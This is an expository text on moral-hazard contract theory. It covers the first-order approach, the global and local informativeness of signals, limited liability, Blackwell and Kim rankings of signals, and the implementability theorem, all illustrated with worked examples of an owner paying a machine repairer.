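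An owner who considers only the neighboring option will try to make care at least as attractive as hurry, which requires the payment after a good year to give at least 2 more units of utility than the payment after a bad one. The cheapest such contract gives utilities of 10.5 and 8.5 and would cost about 25.19 on average if the repairer took care. Under this contract, care and hurry each leave the repairer with 8, but carelessness gives 9, so the repairer will be careless. The old contract, with utilities of 11 and 7 and an average cost of 25.75, does induce care, and hurrying under it gives only 7.5, which is less than care gives.

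The same thing happens with a continuous choice of effort when the agent's net benefit has several peaks. A small change in effort doesn't increase the net benefit at any of the peaks, so the first-order condition doesn't show which peak is highest.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, argue that such cases are common. An academic who normally goes to the office may consider staying at home for the day, not just working one minute less. Going from low to moderate effort may barely raise the chance of discovering a blockbuster drug, while going from high to very high effort may raise it a lot. Other choices, such as whom to hire or where to build a factory, have no natural order, so "slightly less" has no meaning for them.

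### Conditions that justify the approach

William Rogerson gave the best-known sufficient conditions in 1985. First, a higher outcome must always be better evidence of high effort, so that the best contract pays more for it. Second, effort must have diminishing returns, meaning that as effort rises, the chance of an outcome below any given level falls more and more slowly. These conditions imply that the agent's average utility from pay rises at a decreasing rate with effort. If the cost of effort rises at a constant or increasing rate, the agent's net benefit has a single peak.

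The second condition is demanding. Ian Jewitt pointed out that if the outcome is effort plus luck, the condition holds only when the probability density of luck never falls as luck improves, which excludes the bell curve. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Generalized Informativeness Principle*, add that Rogerson's conditions no longer suffice when the principal observes several signals, which is the case Holmström's theorem is about. Jewitt and others later found conditions that cover several signals.

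*Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* proves that the approach works under much weaker conditions than earlier authors required, provided the agent's outside option is good enough. Earlier authors looked for conditions under which it works however poor that option is. The theorem takes the principal's desired action as given and rules out negative payments. It also requires that the agent be sufficiently risk-averse and that the probabilities of the outcomes that most strongly suggest slacking be convex functions of effort. Many standard distributions, including the bell curve, have this last property.

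The outside option matters because it limits how harsh a contract the principal can offer. If the agent has very poor alternatives, the contract can pay nothing until output is quite high. The agent then loses little by giving up, because mediocre results would have earned nothing anyway, and this creates a second peak at very low effort. If the agent has better alternatives, the principal must also pay for mediocre results. Pay then starts at an output so low that the threshold rarely matters, and the second peak disappears.

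In the paper's main example, output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of \$50,000, and the agent has \$50,000 of wealth and logarithmic utility. The approach fails when the outside option is worth −\$1,000 but works at all the positive values shown, up to \$50,000. In nearly all of the paper's numerical experiments, which cover 25 combinations of assumptions, the approach works unless the outside option is about as poor as what the agent would accept from a principal who faced no participation constraint. The exceptions use Student's t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails. Extreme luck is more common under this distribution, so an extremely bad result is weak evidence of slacking.

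The theorem gives no threshold for how good the outside option must be, and there are simple counterexamples with risk-neutral agents. The paper also leaves richer information to future work, so it does not restore Holmström's theorem for every outcome and signal. It does make failures easier to handle, with an algorithm that solves the problem using the first-order condition, finds the agent's most tempting deviation, adds a constraint against it, and repeats until the agent can't gain by deviating. This takes a few milliseconds for the paper's examples.

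### A signal about the wrong deviation

In the earlier example of the repairer who can hurry, suppose that hurried repairers scratch the casing half the time and careful ones scratch it one time in ten. Careless repairers also scratch it one time in ten, because they barely open the machine. For a given kind of repair, whether hurried, careful or careless, scratches are unrelated to how long the machine runs.

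A scratch is informative, since it is evidence of hurry, but it has no value to the owner as a signal. The owner's main problem is to prevent carelessness, and scratches are equally common after careful and careless work. Deducting pay for a scratch would make sense if the owner compared care only with hurry, the adjacent level of effort. Here it would expose the careful repairer to extra risk without making carelessness any less attractive.

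Chaigneau and colleagues illustrate the same point with a manager who can invest in a promising project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project that will probably fail. Hours spent in the office are evidence about shirking, but they are useless if the real temptation is the pet project, which the manager can also pursue from the office. An audit of the investment would help in that case.

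There is also a continuous version, in which effort can take any value from 0 to 1 and the principal wants 1. If effort has increasing returns throughout and higher outcomes are stronger evidence that effort was 1 rather than 0, the only binding constraint is the one that keeps the agent from choosing 0. A signal whose distribution is the same at 0 and 1 is then worthless, even if it reveals small reductions in effort.

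A signal is *locally informative* if it helps to distinguish the intended effort from neighboring ones, and *globally informative* if it helps to distinguish the intended effort from every other effort. Formally, let $p_e(x,y)$ be the probability of outcome $x$ and signal $y$ under effort $e$, and let $e^*$ be the intended effort. The signal is globally informative if, for every other effort $e$, the ratio $p_e(x,y)/p_{e^*}(x,y)$ varies with $y$ at some outcome $x$.

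### When two temptations cancel out

A globally informative signal can lack value even though it is evidence about whichever deviation is tempting, as Chaigneau and colleagues show with a small example. Their numbers fit the case of a repairer who looks after a machine with two belts. The repairer can service both belts, losing 1 unit of utility, or skip either one, losing none. Other work would give the repairer a utility of 0. At the end of the year, the owner sees whether the year was good and which belt is more worn.

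| What the repairer does | Good year, left belt more worn | Good year, right belt more worn | Bad year, left belt more worn | Bad year, right belt more worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services both belts | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Skips the left belt | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Skips the right belt | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 |

After a good year, the relative wear of the two belts is evidence about both shortcuts. If the repairer skipped one belt, that belt is twice as likely as the other to be the more worn. If the repairer serviced both, each is equally likely to be the more worn. The signal is therefore globally informative.

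Let $u_{GL}$ be the utility of the payment after a good year in which the left belt is more worn, and define $u_{GR}$, $u_{BL}$ and $u_{BR}$ in the same way, with $B$ for a bad year. A repairer who services both belts has an average utility of $\tfrac14(u_{GL}+u_{GR}+u_{BL}+u_{BR})-1$. One who skips the left belt has $\tfrac14u_{GL}+\tfrac18u_{GR}+\tfrac5{16}(u_{BL}+u_{BR})$. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by 16 gives the second line below. The first line is the participation constraint, and the third is the constraint against skipping the right belt:

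$$u_{GL}+u_{GR}+u_{BL}+u_{BR}\ge 4,$$
$$2u_{GR}-(u_{BL}+u_{BR})\ge 16,$$
$$2u_{GL}-(u_{BL}+u_{BR})\ge 16.$$

In any contract that satisfies all three lines, we can replace both $u_{GL}$ and $u_{GR}$ with their average. The first line does not change, and the other two still hold because averaging those two lines gives $u_{GL}+u_{GR}-(u_{BL}+u_{BR})\ge 16$. Replacing $u_{BL}$ and $u_{BR}$ with their average changes none of the lines. Since the repairer is risk-averse, steadier pay with the same average utility is cheaper. Under the best contract, pay therefore does not depend on the wear. The repairer gets a utility of 5 after a good year and −3 after a bad one, and both incentive constraints hold with equality.

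Holmström's method of improving a contract fails here. Suppose the owner raises the repairer's utility in a good year by $\delta$ when the right belt is more worn and lowers it by $\delta$ when the left belt is more worn. A repairer who services both belts has the same utility on average as before. Skipping the left belt becomes less attractive by $\delta/8$, but skipping the right belt becomes more attractive by the same amount.

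The rule for optimal pay explains the coincidence. With several possible deviations and separable utility, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{U'(s(x,y))}=\lambda+\sum_{e\neq e^*}\mu_e\left[1-\frac{p_e(x,y)}{p_{e^*}(x,y)}\right],$$

where $\mu_e$ is the *shadow price* of the constraint against effort $e$, that is, the value to the principal of loosening it slightly. After a good year, the sum is half the shadow price for skipping the right belt if the left belt is more worn, and half the shadow price for skipping the left belt if the right belt is more worn. The best contract ignores the signal only if the two shadow prices are equal, as they are here because the two shortcuts are equally tempting.

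A small change breaks the tie. With the repairer's earlier utility function, $2\sqrt{w}$, and outside option of 8, each utility in the best contract rises by 8, and the average payment is 24.25. Now suppose that skipping the right belt lowers the repairer's utility by 0.1, so that skipping the left is slightly more tempting. The owner should then pay 43.56 after a good year if the right belt is more worn, 38.44 after a good year if the left one is, and 6.76 after a bad year. The average payment falls to 23.88.

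### The repaired theorem

Chaigneau and colleagues prove that examples like the two belts are exceptional. If there are finitely many efforts, outcomes and signals, then for any effort that the principal cannot induce with a flat wage, a globally informative signal is valuable for all combinations of probabilities and effort costs except a set of *measure zero*. A combination drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of being an exception.

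The proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Suppose that the best contract ignores the signal and that two incentive constraints bind. The pay rule gives one equation for each pair of outcome and signal, and the three binding constraints give three more. The unknowns are the three shadow prices and one payment for each outcome, because pay doesn't depend on the signal. In the belt example there are seven equations and five unknowns. The paper verifies that the equations are independent enough for Sard's theorem to apply, which means that they have a solution only for exceptional parameters.

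Chaigneau and colleagues show that two constraints bind at once over whole ranges of parameters. The counterexample is exceptional because the constraints' shadow prices are equal.

But nobody chooses the features of a job at random, and a job may well have two interchangeable shortcuts. Even a near tie makes a signal almost worthless. If skipping the right belt costs 0.01 instead of 0.1, the record of wear saves the owner about 0.04 instead of 0.37.

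If a signal is not globally informative, like scratches on the casing, it provides no evidence beyond the outcome about some deviation. For a range of effort costs, this deviation is the only tempting one, so the signal is worthless. Global informativeness is therefore the weakest condition that, apart from exceptional cases, makes a signal valuable when one knows nothing about the costs of effort. A principal who knows that a single constraint binds needs less, since any signal that is informative about the deviation in that constraint is valuable.

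The half of Holmström's theorem about uninformative signals still holds in full. Its proof leaves the agent's utility from every action unchanged, so it doesn't depend on which deviation is tempting. Chaigneau and colleagues extend this proof to any utility function under which effort does not affect the agent's attitude to risk. The half about informative signals holds only in the repaired form, which requires global informativeness and has exceptions.

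### When the agent cannot be made to pay

Risk aversion is essential to Holmström's theorem. Suppose that the repairer is risk-neutral, that care costs 2 in money, that other work would pay nothing, and that only care and carelessness are possible. An owner who could see effort would pay 2 for care. When effort is hidden, the owner can pay 3 after a good year and charge the repairer 1 after a bad one. This makes care worthwhile and still costs the owner only 2 on average, the same as when effort is visible, so no further signal can help.

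*Limited liability* requires every payment to be zero or more, which rules out the charge. The cheapest contract that induces care then pays 4 after a good year and nothing after a bad one, and costs 3 on average.

The record of power surges reduced the average cost of paying a risk-averse repairer by about 0.56 in the earlier example, but it has no value here. It separates breakdowns that a surge can explain from those that suggest carelessness, but the repairer already gets zero after both. Paying something after a surge would reward careful and careless repairers equally.

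In general, if careful work costs $c$, the lowest average payment that induces it is

$$\frac{c}{1-\min\,(f_L/f_H)},$$

where the minimum is taken over all possible observations. Only the observation with the highest likelihood ratio $f_H/f_L$ matters, because each unit of average pay provides the most incentive there.

A signal that raises the maximum is valuable. Suppose that, after a good year, a machine passes a vibration test two times in three if the work was careful and one time in three if it was not. A good year with a pass is then six times as likely after careful work as after careless work, while a good year alone is three times as likely. The owner can pay 4.80 for a good year with a pass and nothing otherwise, which lowers the average payment from 3 to 2.40. A repairer whose machine has a good year but fails the test gets nothing, even though that result is also evidence of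 care.

Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, prove the corresponding result for a continuous choice of effort, under a condition of diminishing returns. A fixed payment and a single bonus are enough, however much information the principal has. In one of their examples, the principal runs several independent pass-or-fail checks on the agent's work. The best contract pays the bonus only if the agent passes all of them, so the agent is paid the same after one failure as after several.

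These contracts can be unrealistic, because the best evidence of effort may be a rare event that requires an enormous bonus. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints*, add an upper limit on pay, such as the firm's whole output. They assume that higher output is better evidence of effort. A risk-neutral manager then gets nothing when output is below a threshold and the maximum when it is above. They prove that the best contract depends on the signal if and only if the signal changes the optimal threshold. Evidence about effort has no value at outputs far from the threshold, because pay there is already zero or the maximum.

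They also consider a rule that pay cannot rise too steeply with output. The best contract then gives the manager a share of any output above a threshold, like a stock option. The signal is valuable only if it changes how strongly output above the threshold suggests effort. For example, a credit rating may show how badly a firm has defaulted on its debts, and so be evidence about effort when output is low. But the manager-owner of a defaulting firm already gets nothing, so the rating has no value for the contract if solvent firms get poor ratings only because of outside events, such as the bankruptcy of a major customer.

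*How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb 2021), the article from this project published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2022, deals with risk-averse managers. Limited liability still creates an output threshold below which pay is zero, so a signal can affect only the threshold and the payments above it. Good news about the manager need not lower the threshold. For example, having few competitors may be evidence that a manager developed good products and drove rivals out, but high output is also more impressive in a crowded market. If the second effect is stronger, the best contract may start paying at a lower output when there are many competitors.

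### Ranking signals by their value

So far, one source of information has contained everything in the other. To compare two separate signals, $y$ and $z$, one can use Blackwell's criterion, under which $y$ is better if adding noise to it reproduces $z$:

$$f(z\mid a)=\int \varphi(z\mid y)\,f(y\mid a)\,dy,$$

where the noise $\varphi$ does not depend on the action. Xie (2015), in *Information, Risk Sharing and Incentives in Agency Problems*, credits Gjesdal (1982) and Grossman and Hart (1983) with proving that a risk-neutral principal can then do at least as well with $y$. The principal could generate an artificial $z$ from $y$ and pay as if it were the real one, which would give the agent the same incentives. A sure payment for each $y$, with the same average utility, would be at least as cheap. The argument covers every deviation, large or small, and so does not need the first-order approach.

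Kim's weaker criterion of 1995 uses the distribution of $f_a/f$ when the agent takes the intended action. Under this criterion, $y$ is better than $z$ if the distribution of its ratio is a *mean-preserving spread* of that of $z$'s ratio, meaning that it is the same as the distribution of $z$'s ratio plus noise that averages zero. As Xie explains, Kim proved that the criterion is sufficient when the first-order approach is valid, and Jewitt later proved that it is also necessary for a ranking that holds for all risk-neutral principals. Kim's criterion ranks more pairs than Blackwell's because the principal needs evidence only about small deviations.

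With two levels of effort, the corresponding ratio is $f_L/f_H$, which averages 1 under careful work. If the owner knows only whether the year was good, the ratio is 3 after every bad year. With the record of surges, the ratio is 1 after some bad years and 11 after others. These ratios still average 3 under careful work, so the record produces a mean-preserving spread of the ratio, and the owner can do at least as well with it for any repairer. The owner does strictly better with the record when the repairer is risk-averse, and equally well when the repairer is risk-neutral and cannot pay.

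Other signals have no ranking that holds for all agents. Suppose the owner can base pay on only one of two tests. The strict test passes 50% of careful repairers and 10% of careless ones, while the lenient test passes 90% and 50%. With the risk-averse repairer, the risk costs the owner about 1.56 under the strict test and 0.56 under the lenient one, because failing the lenient test is strong evidence of carelessness and careful repairers rarely fail it. With the risk-neutral repairer who cannot pay, the average payment is 2.50 under the strict test and 4.50 under the lenient one, because the owner can only offer rewards and the lenient test rewards careless repairers too often.

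Demougin and Fluet show that for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, the principal can rank any two sources of information for a given action using only the proportional rate at which the chance of earning the bonus rises with effort. The ranking can change when the principal wants a different action.

A risk-averse principal also needs information to share risk. If the contract already includes the outcome, signals are useful only for incentives, as in Holmström's theorem. But the outcome may be known only after the principal has to pay the agent, or be too expensive to verify. Xie shows that a risk-averse principal strictly gains from adding the outcome to a contract based on another signal, unless that signal already reveals the outcome. The principal gains even if the outcome provides no further evidence of effort. When the contract cannot include the outcome, signals that help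 predict it can therefore also be valuable. Gjesdal gave a sufficient condition for ranking signals in this case, and Xie relaxes it under the first-order approach.

In 1982 Holmström still called the necessity of Blackwell's criterion in agency problems "an open question". The condition that Xia derived for separable problems settles this question without the first-order approach. In Xia's model, the agent's action affects the true state of performance, and the principal sees only a noisy measure of that state. A contract gives the agent an average utility in each state, and only this list of utilities affects the agent's choice. One measure is better than another if it lets the principal create every list that the other does.

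The set of possible lists depends on the problem. For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, Xia compares the lists that the principal can create with payments of zero or more. The comparison that holds for all attitudes to risk uses payments between zero and some upper limit. A limit is appropriate because large rewards add less and less utility for a risk-averse agent, while very large punishments would make the agent refuse the job. Kailin Chen independently found the same condition in 2025 for agents who can choose any distribution of outcomes at a cost. With only two states, the condition is the same as Blackwell's.

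The ranking also depends on the agent's job. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, considers a consultant who must find out whether a new product will be profitable. The firm must pay the consultant before the answer is known, so it bases pay on the consultant's report and on early sales. Suppose one measure of early sales is high with probability 0.7 for a profitable product and 0.3 for an unprofitable one, while another is high with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Blackwell's criterion cannot rank these measures, and neither is always cheaper for motivating an agent who makes the product. But the first is always cheaper for motivating the consultant. A bonus for high sales, whatever the report, can motivate a producer to improve the product, but it gives the consultant no reason to investigate. The consultant's pay must depend on whether the report matches the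 sales, and the first measure makes that match a better test of the report.

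## Which actions payments can bring about

In the examples so far, the owner could always get a careful repair by paying enough for good results, and better information only lowered the price. But some actions cannot be induced by any payment scheme. An action is *implementable* if some payment scheme satisfies every incentive constraint, and whether such a scheme exists depends on the agent's other available actions.

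Suppose the repairer can neglect the machine, patch it or overhaul it. A neglected machine never has a good year, a patched one has a good year half the time, and an overhauled one always does. Neglect costs the repairer nothing, a patch costs $c$ and an overhaul costs 2. The repairer has no other work and is risk-neutral, so these costs are in money. The owner wants a patch and pays $w$ more after a good year than after a bad one.

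The repairer prefers patching to neglect only if $w/2 - c \ge 0$, so the bonus $w$ must be at least $2c$. He prefers patching to overhauling only if $w/2 - c \ge w - 2$, so $w$ must be at most $4 - 2c$. Both conditions can hold only if $c$ is at most 1. If a patch costs 0.9, any $w$ from 1.8 to 2.2 works. If it costs 1.2, no bonus works, because $w$ must be at least 2.4 to prevent neglect and at most 1.6 to prevent an overhaul.

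The repairer could instead toss a coin, overhauling the machine on heads and neglecting it on tails. This gives the same chance of a good year as patching, so it brings the same average pay under any contract, but its average cost is 1, which is 0.2 less than the cost of patching. Since the coin toss is an average of overhaul and neglect, at least one of those two must be better for the repairer than patching on its own.

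### The implementability theorem

The theorem generalizes this example. With finitely many actions and observations, an action is implementable unless some mixture of other actions gives the same distribution of observations at a strictly lower average cost. Economists usually credit the theorem to Hermalin and Katz's *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991). *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models* (Sekiguchi, 2001) traces it to a 1956 theorem by Ky Fan on systems of linear inequalities.

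Let $z$ be everything the contract can depend on, whether an outcome alone or an outcome with a signal. Let $p_e(z)$ be the probability of $z$ under effort $e$, let $c_e$ be the cost of that effort to the agent, and let $u(z)$ be the agent's utility from the payment after $z$. To implement effort $e^*$, the principal needs

$$\sum_z \left[p_{e^*}(z) - p_e(z)\right] u(z) \;\ge\; c_{e^*} - c_e \quad \text{for every other effort } e.$$

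These constraints are linear in the utilities $u(z)$, even if the agent's utility is nonlinear in the payments. The principal can therefore solve for the utilities first and then convert them into payments.

By *Farkas's lemma*, a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply the inequalities by nonnegative weights and add them up so that the unknowns cancel and a contradiction remains. In the example with a patch that costs 1.2, multiplying each constraint by one half and adding them gives $0 \ge 0.2$.

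In general, a contradiction requires weights $\lambda_e \ge 0$ with

$$\sum_{e \ne e^*} \lambda_e\left[p_{e^*}(z) - p_e(z)\right] = 0 \text{ for every } z, \qquad \sum_{e \ne e^*} \lambda_e\,(c_{e^*} - c_e) > 0.$$

At least one weight must be positive, or the second sum would be zero. Divide each weight by their total to get new weights $\gamma_e$ that add up to 1. The two conditions become

$$\sum_{e \ne e^*} \gamma_e\, p_e(z) = p_{e^*}(z) \text{ for every } z, \qquad \sum_{e \ne e^*} \gamma_e\, c_e < c_{e^*}.$$

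The weights $\gamma_e$ are thus the probabilities in a mixture of actions that produces the same distribution of outcomes as $e^*$ at a lower expected effort cost. If no such mixture exists, the constraints do not lead to a contradiction, so they have a solution.

It is easy to see that a cheaper imitation rules an action out. As Sekiguchi remarks, the surprising half is that nothing else does.

The participation and limited liability constraints don't change which actions payments can bring about. Adding the same amount to every $u(z)$ preserves the incentive constraints, so the principal can raise all the utilities until the agent accepts the job and no payment is negative. However, the principal must be able to create large enough differences in utility. Sekiguchi assumes that the utility of money has no upper or lower limit. If it has an upper limit, some actions that pass the test may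 require more utility than any payment can provide.

With two outcomes, the theorem can be shown on a graph. Each action is a point, with its chance of success on the horizontal axis and its cost on the vertical axis. An action is implementable if a straight line can pass through its point without passing above any other point, and the slope of that line is the bonus. A patch that costs 0.9 lies below the line from neglect to overhaul, and lines with slopes from 1.8 to 2.2 meet this condition. A patch that costs 1.2 lies above the line from neglect to overhaul, so any line through it passes above at least one of those two points.

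Payments can always implement an action that makes some observation more likely than any other action does, such as the overhaul, because averaging the other actions' lower probabilities of that observation cannot produce the higher one. A flat wage implements the action that costs the agent least.

The test is stricter if pay may never fall as output rises. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) covers this case. A mixture of other actions then rules an action out if the mixture costs the agent less and is at least as likely to reach every level of output, even if the two have different output distributions. For example, such a contract can't induce a mediocre result if the agent could produce a better one at lower cost.

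### From feasibility to price

The weights in the proof also put a lower bound on what the principal must pay. In the example with limited liability, multiply the constraint against neglect by $1+t$ and the constraint against overhauling by $t$, for any $t \ge 0$, and add them. The result is

$$\text{average pay} \;\ge\; c + (2c-2)\,t.$$

If a patch costs 0.9, the best bound is at $t = 0$, and a bonus of 1.8 attains it with average pay of 0.9. If a patch costs 1.2, the bound is $1.2 + 0.4t$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases, so no finite payment is enough.

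This is an instance of linear programming duality. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, describe how to find a best contract by solving one linear program for each action. Each program finds the lowest average payment that induces the action or shows that the action is not implementable. The principal then compares the profits from the implementable actions.

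The proof also assumes that the agent values a coin toss at its average. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) considers a cautious agent who faces several possible payment rules and judges each action by whichever rule pays least for it. Suppose the owner will pay 2.4 either for a good year or for a bad year, and the repairer doesn't know which. A patch brings in 1.2 on average under either rule, which just covers its cost of 1.2. Neglect earns nothing if the owner pays for a good year, and an overhaul loses 2 if the owner pays for a bad one, so the cautious repairer is willing to patch. Under such contracts, only a single cheaper action with the same distribution makes an action impossible to implement, and mixtures no longer do.

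But a repairer who really tosses a coin also gets 1.2 on average under both rules and saves 0.2 in effort. *Ambiguous Contracts* proves that the principal's advantage disappears when the agent can hedge in this way. Decision theorists disagree about whether people see a private coin toss as protection against an unclear contract.

### What a signal does for feasibility and for cost

Suppose the owner can also check the machine for fresh sealant, which is present with probability 0.8 after a patch and 0.2 after neglect or an overhaul. The coin toss between neglect and an overhaul no longer produces the same distribution of outcomes as a patch, because it leaves sealant with probability only 0.2. If a patch costs the repairer 1.2, the owner can induce it by paying a bonus of 2 whenever there is sealant, regardless of how the year turns out. The repairer then nets $1.6 - 1.2 = 0.4$ from patching,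 0.4 from neglect and $-1.6$ from an overhaul, so patching is at least as good as either alternative.

The signal makes the patch feasible, but this bonus costs the owner 1.6 on average. If, for any given action by the repairer, the presence of sealant is independent of whether the year is good, the owner can instead pay 3 for a good year with sealant and nothing otherwise. A patched machine meets both conditions with probability 0.4, so average pay falls to 1.2, which just covers the cost of a patch.

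A much weaker signal would also make the patch feasible. Suppose the probability of sealant is 0.21 after a patch and 0.20 otherwise. With limited liability, the cheapest contract pays 25 for sealant and a good year, 15 for sealant and a bad year, and nothing without sealant. All three actions then net the repairer 3, so the repairer is willing to patch. The owner pays 4.2 on average for work that costs 1.2. The patch is feasible exactly when the signal distinguishes it from its imitation, but the owner has to pay more when the signal is weaker.

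A signal can help implement the patch even if it is just as common after the coin toss between neglect and overhaul. Suppose sealant appears with probability 0.1 after neglect, 0.5 after a patch and 0.9 after an overhaul. The probability of sealant is then 0.5 after either the toss or a patch, but sealant and good years nearly always come together after the toss, while they are unrelated after a patch. A bonus of 3 for a good year without sealant or a bad year with it implements the patch.

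*The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) observes that when an outcome has several components that are independent for any given action, mixing actions usually makes those components correlated. A mixture therefore almost never reproduces another action's outcome distribution. Actions that no contract can implement are thus rare when the principal observes many such components, though they are easy to construct when the principal sees only success or failure.

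If an action is already implementable, information affects only the cost of inducing it. Xia divides the principal's total cost into what the action would cost if the contract could specify it, which information cannot change, and the extra cost that arises because the contract can't. The informativeness theorem concerns this extra cost. It starts from a best contract that already induces some action, so it does not cover a signal that makes a new action implementable.

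Hermalin and Katz also distinguished the set of actions the principal can induce from the cost of inducing them. They studied an owner who sees the action but can't prove it to a court, and who can offer a new contract before the outcome is known. The risk-averse repairer from the first example would accept a sure 25 in place of the contract after careful work, and a sure 16 after careless work. An owner who sees the work can offer whichever sum applies, so the repairer has the same reason to take care but bears no risk.

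The owner in Stole's version of renegotiation could not see the work and would have offered 25 to everyone, which destroyed the incentive. Here the extra cost disappears for any implementable action, but actions that were not implementable remain so. Hermalin and Katz found that the first best is always attainable if the agent makes the new offer instead. Their proof for a related case, where both sides have bargaining power, contained an error. *Implementing the first best in an agency relationship with renegotiation* (Edlin and Hermalin, 2001) corrected it under a slightly stronger assumption.

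### Selling the project to the agent

If both parties are risk-neutral and the contract can depend on everything the principal values, the efficient action is always implementable. As in Harris and Raviv's proof, the principal can sell the project for a fixed fee $k$, so that $s(x) = x - k$. The agent then chooses the action that maximizes

$$E[x \mid a] - V(a) - k,$$

which is the total welfare of the two parties minus a constant.

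The theorem gives a second proof that payments can bring about the efficient action. Suppose a mixture of other actions imitated the efficient action at a lower cost. The mixture would produce the same average value, so its average welfare would be higher. At least one action in it would have higher welfare than the efficient action, which is a contradiction. In the example, a patch that costs 1.2 is never efficient, however much the owner values a good year.

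This works only if the contract includes everything of value. Suppose that only a patch preserves the machine's original casing, which the owner values at 1 but nobody can verify. If a good year is worth 2, neglect and overhaul each give total welfare of 0, and a patch that costs 1.2 gives 0.8. The patch is now efficient, but no contract can bring it about without the sealant check.

The result also fails when the repairer is risk averse, as an example from Sekiguchi shows. Restated for the repairer, the chance of a good year is 0.1 after neglect, 0.5 after a patch and 0.9 after an overhaul, and a good year is worth 5 to the owner. The repairer's utility from a payment $w$ is $\sqrt{w}$, and the three actions lower utility by 0, 1 and 1.9. An owner who could see the work would pay 0 for neglect, 1 for a patch and $1.9^2 = 3.61$ for an overhaul. Average profits would be 0.50, 1.50 and 0.89,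 so the patch is first best. But a coin toss between neglect and an overhaul gives the same chance of a good year as the patch and lowers utility by only 0.95 on average, so the patch is not implementable.

The owner and the repairer rank the actions differently because the owner counts the money needed to compensate the repairer, which rises faster than the repairer's loss of utility. An owner who could watch the coin toss and enforce its result would prefer the toss to the patch, since the toss costs only $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$. Sekiguchi proves that a first-best action is implementable if it remains the best choice even when the principal could enforce such tosses.

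Sekiguchi also adapts the sale to a risk-averse agent. The principal sets each payment so that the agent's *utility* from it, rather than the amount of money, equals $x - k$. The agent then acts as a risk-neutral buyer of the project would. This action is therefore implementable, but the payments may expose the agent to a lot of risk, and the parties may prefer a different action if effort were visible.

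### Effort lost to limited liability

A principal who can implement the efficient action may still prefer another. Suppose a risk-neutral agent succeeds half the time without effort and always succeeds with effort, which costs the agent 1. Success is worth $v$ to the principal, and failure is worth nothing. Effort changes total welfare from $v/2$ to $v - 1$, so it is efficient if $v$ is more than 2.

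Without limited liability, the principal could pay 1 after a success and charge 1 after a failure. Working and shirking would each give the agent 0 on average, so the agent would be willing to work, and the principal would keep $v - 1$. With limited liability, the principal cannot pay less than 0 after a failure. The payment $w$ after a success must then satisfy $w - 1 \ge w/2$, or $w \ge 2$. The principal gets at most $v - 2$ from inducing work, compared with $v/2$ from paying nothing and accepting a success half the time. When $v$ is between 2 and 4, the principal prefers shirking although work is efficient.

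At $v = 3$, for example, work would create a total of 2, divided equally between the two parties. Shirking creates only 1.5, but the principal gets all of it. Economists call the agent's gain above the cost of effort a *rent*. The rent is only a transfer between the parties, but the principal treats it as a cost and avoids paying it by letting the agent shirk.

The problem is less serious when the agent has more wealth. If the agent can pay up to 0.5 after a failure, the payment after a success can fall to 1.5, and the principal prefers work whenever $v$ is more than 3. If the agent can pay 1, the loss disappears. Evidence about effort can also reduce the rent, like the vibration test in the earlier example.

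Alon, Lavi and colleagues (2021), in *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency*, use a similar example, in which an agent either works or shirks, to show why hidden effort matters even with one principal. They call selling the project to the agent a trivial but unrealistic solution, because freelancers do not usually pay employers for the right to work. With several principals, the agent responds only to the total of their payments, so the same feasibility tests apply to that total.

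Payments can still induce efficient actions under limited liability. If no outcome is worth less than zero, the principal can set the fee $k$ to zero and give the agent the entire outcome. Every payment is then zero or more, and the agent acts efficiently, but the principal earns nothing. The principal can instead keep a share of the outcome, but this sacrifices some efficiency.

According to the 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues, if the agent has $n$ actions, one of them free, some contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the outcome gives the principal at least $1/n$ of the highest possible total welfare. This guarantee is weak when there are many actions. In the worst cases for these contracts, a more complicated contract can recover nearly all of the welfare.

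### Certainty, proof and rare penalties

Without luck, paying only for the right outcome achieves the first best, even if the agent is risk-averse and has limited liability.

When luck does matter, penalizing outcomes that prove slacking can also deter it. In the earlier example with luck between 0 and 1, the penalty does not have to be severe. An agent who reduces effort from $a^*$ by $\delta \le 1$ produces less than $a^*$ with probability $\delta$. If $V$ is convex, the reduction saves at most $V'(a^*)\,\delta$ in utility, so a penalty that lowers utility by $V'(a^*)$ is enough to deter it.

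Mirrlees found that a principal can come close to the first best even when no outcome proves that the agent slacked. Suppose luck follows a bell curve. Very low output is possible after diligent work, but the evidence of slacking grows stronger without limit as output falls. The principal can pay a flat wage, with a severe penalty only if output is below some very low threshold.

Let the standard deviation of luck be 1, and let the threshold be $d$ below the output expected from the intended effort. Write $\Phi(-d)$ for the probability that luck falls below $-d$, and $\varphi(-d)$ for its density there. A small increase in effort reduces the chance of the penalty at the rate $\varphi(-d)$. The penalty $P$, measured in utility, must therefore satisfy $P\,\varphi(-d) = V'(a^*)$. The diligent agent's average loss from the penalty is

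$$P\,\Phi(-d) = V'(a^*)\,\frac{\Phi(-d)}{\varphi(-d)},$$

which is less than $V'(a^*)/d$. The principal has to raise the flat wage to make up for this loss, but as the threshold falls the loss shrinks toward zero, even though the penalty grows without limit. For $V'(a^*) = 1$, the figures are as follows.

| Threshold below expected output | Chance that a diligent agent suffers the penalty | Penalty in utility | Average loss of utility |
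|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 741 | 226 | 0.30 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 673,000 | 0.19 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.10 |

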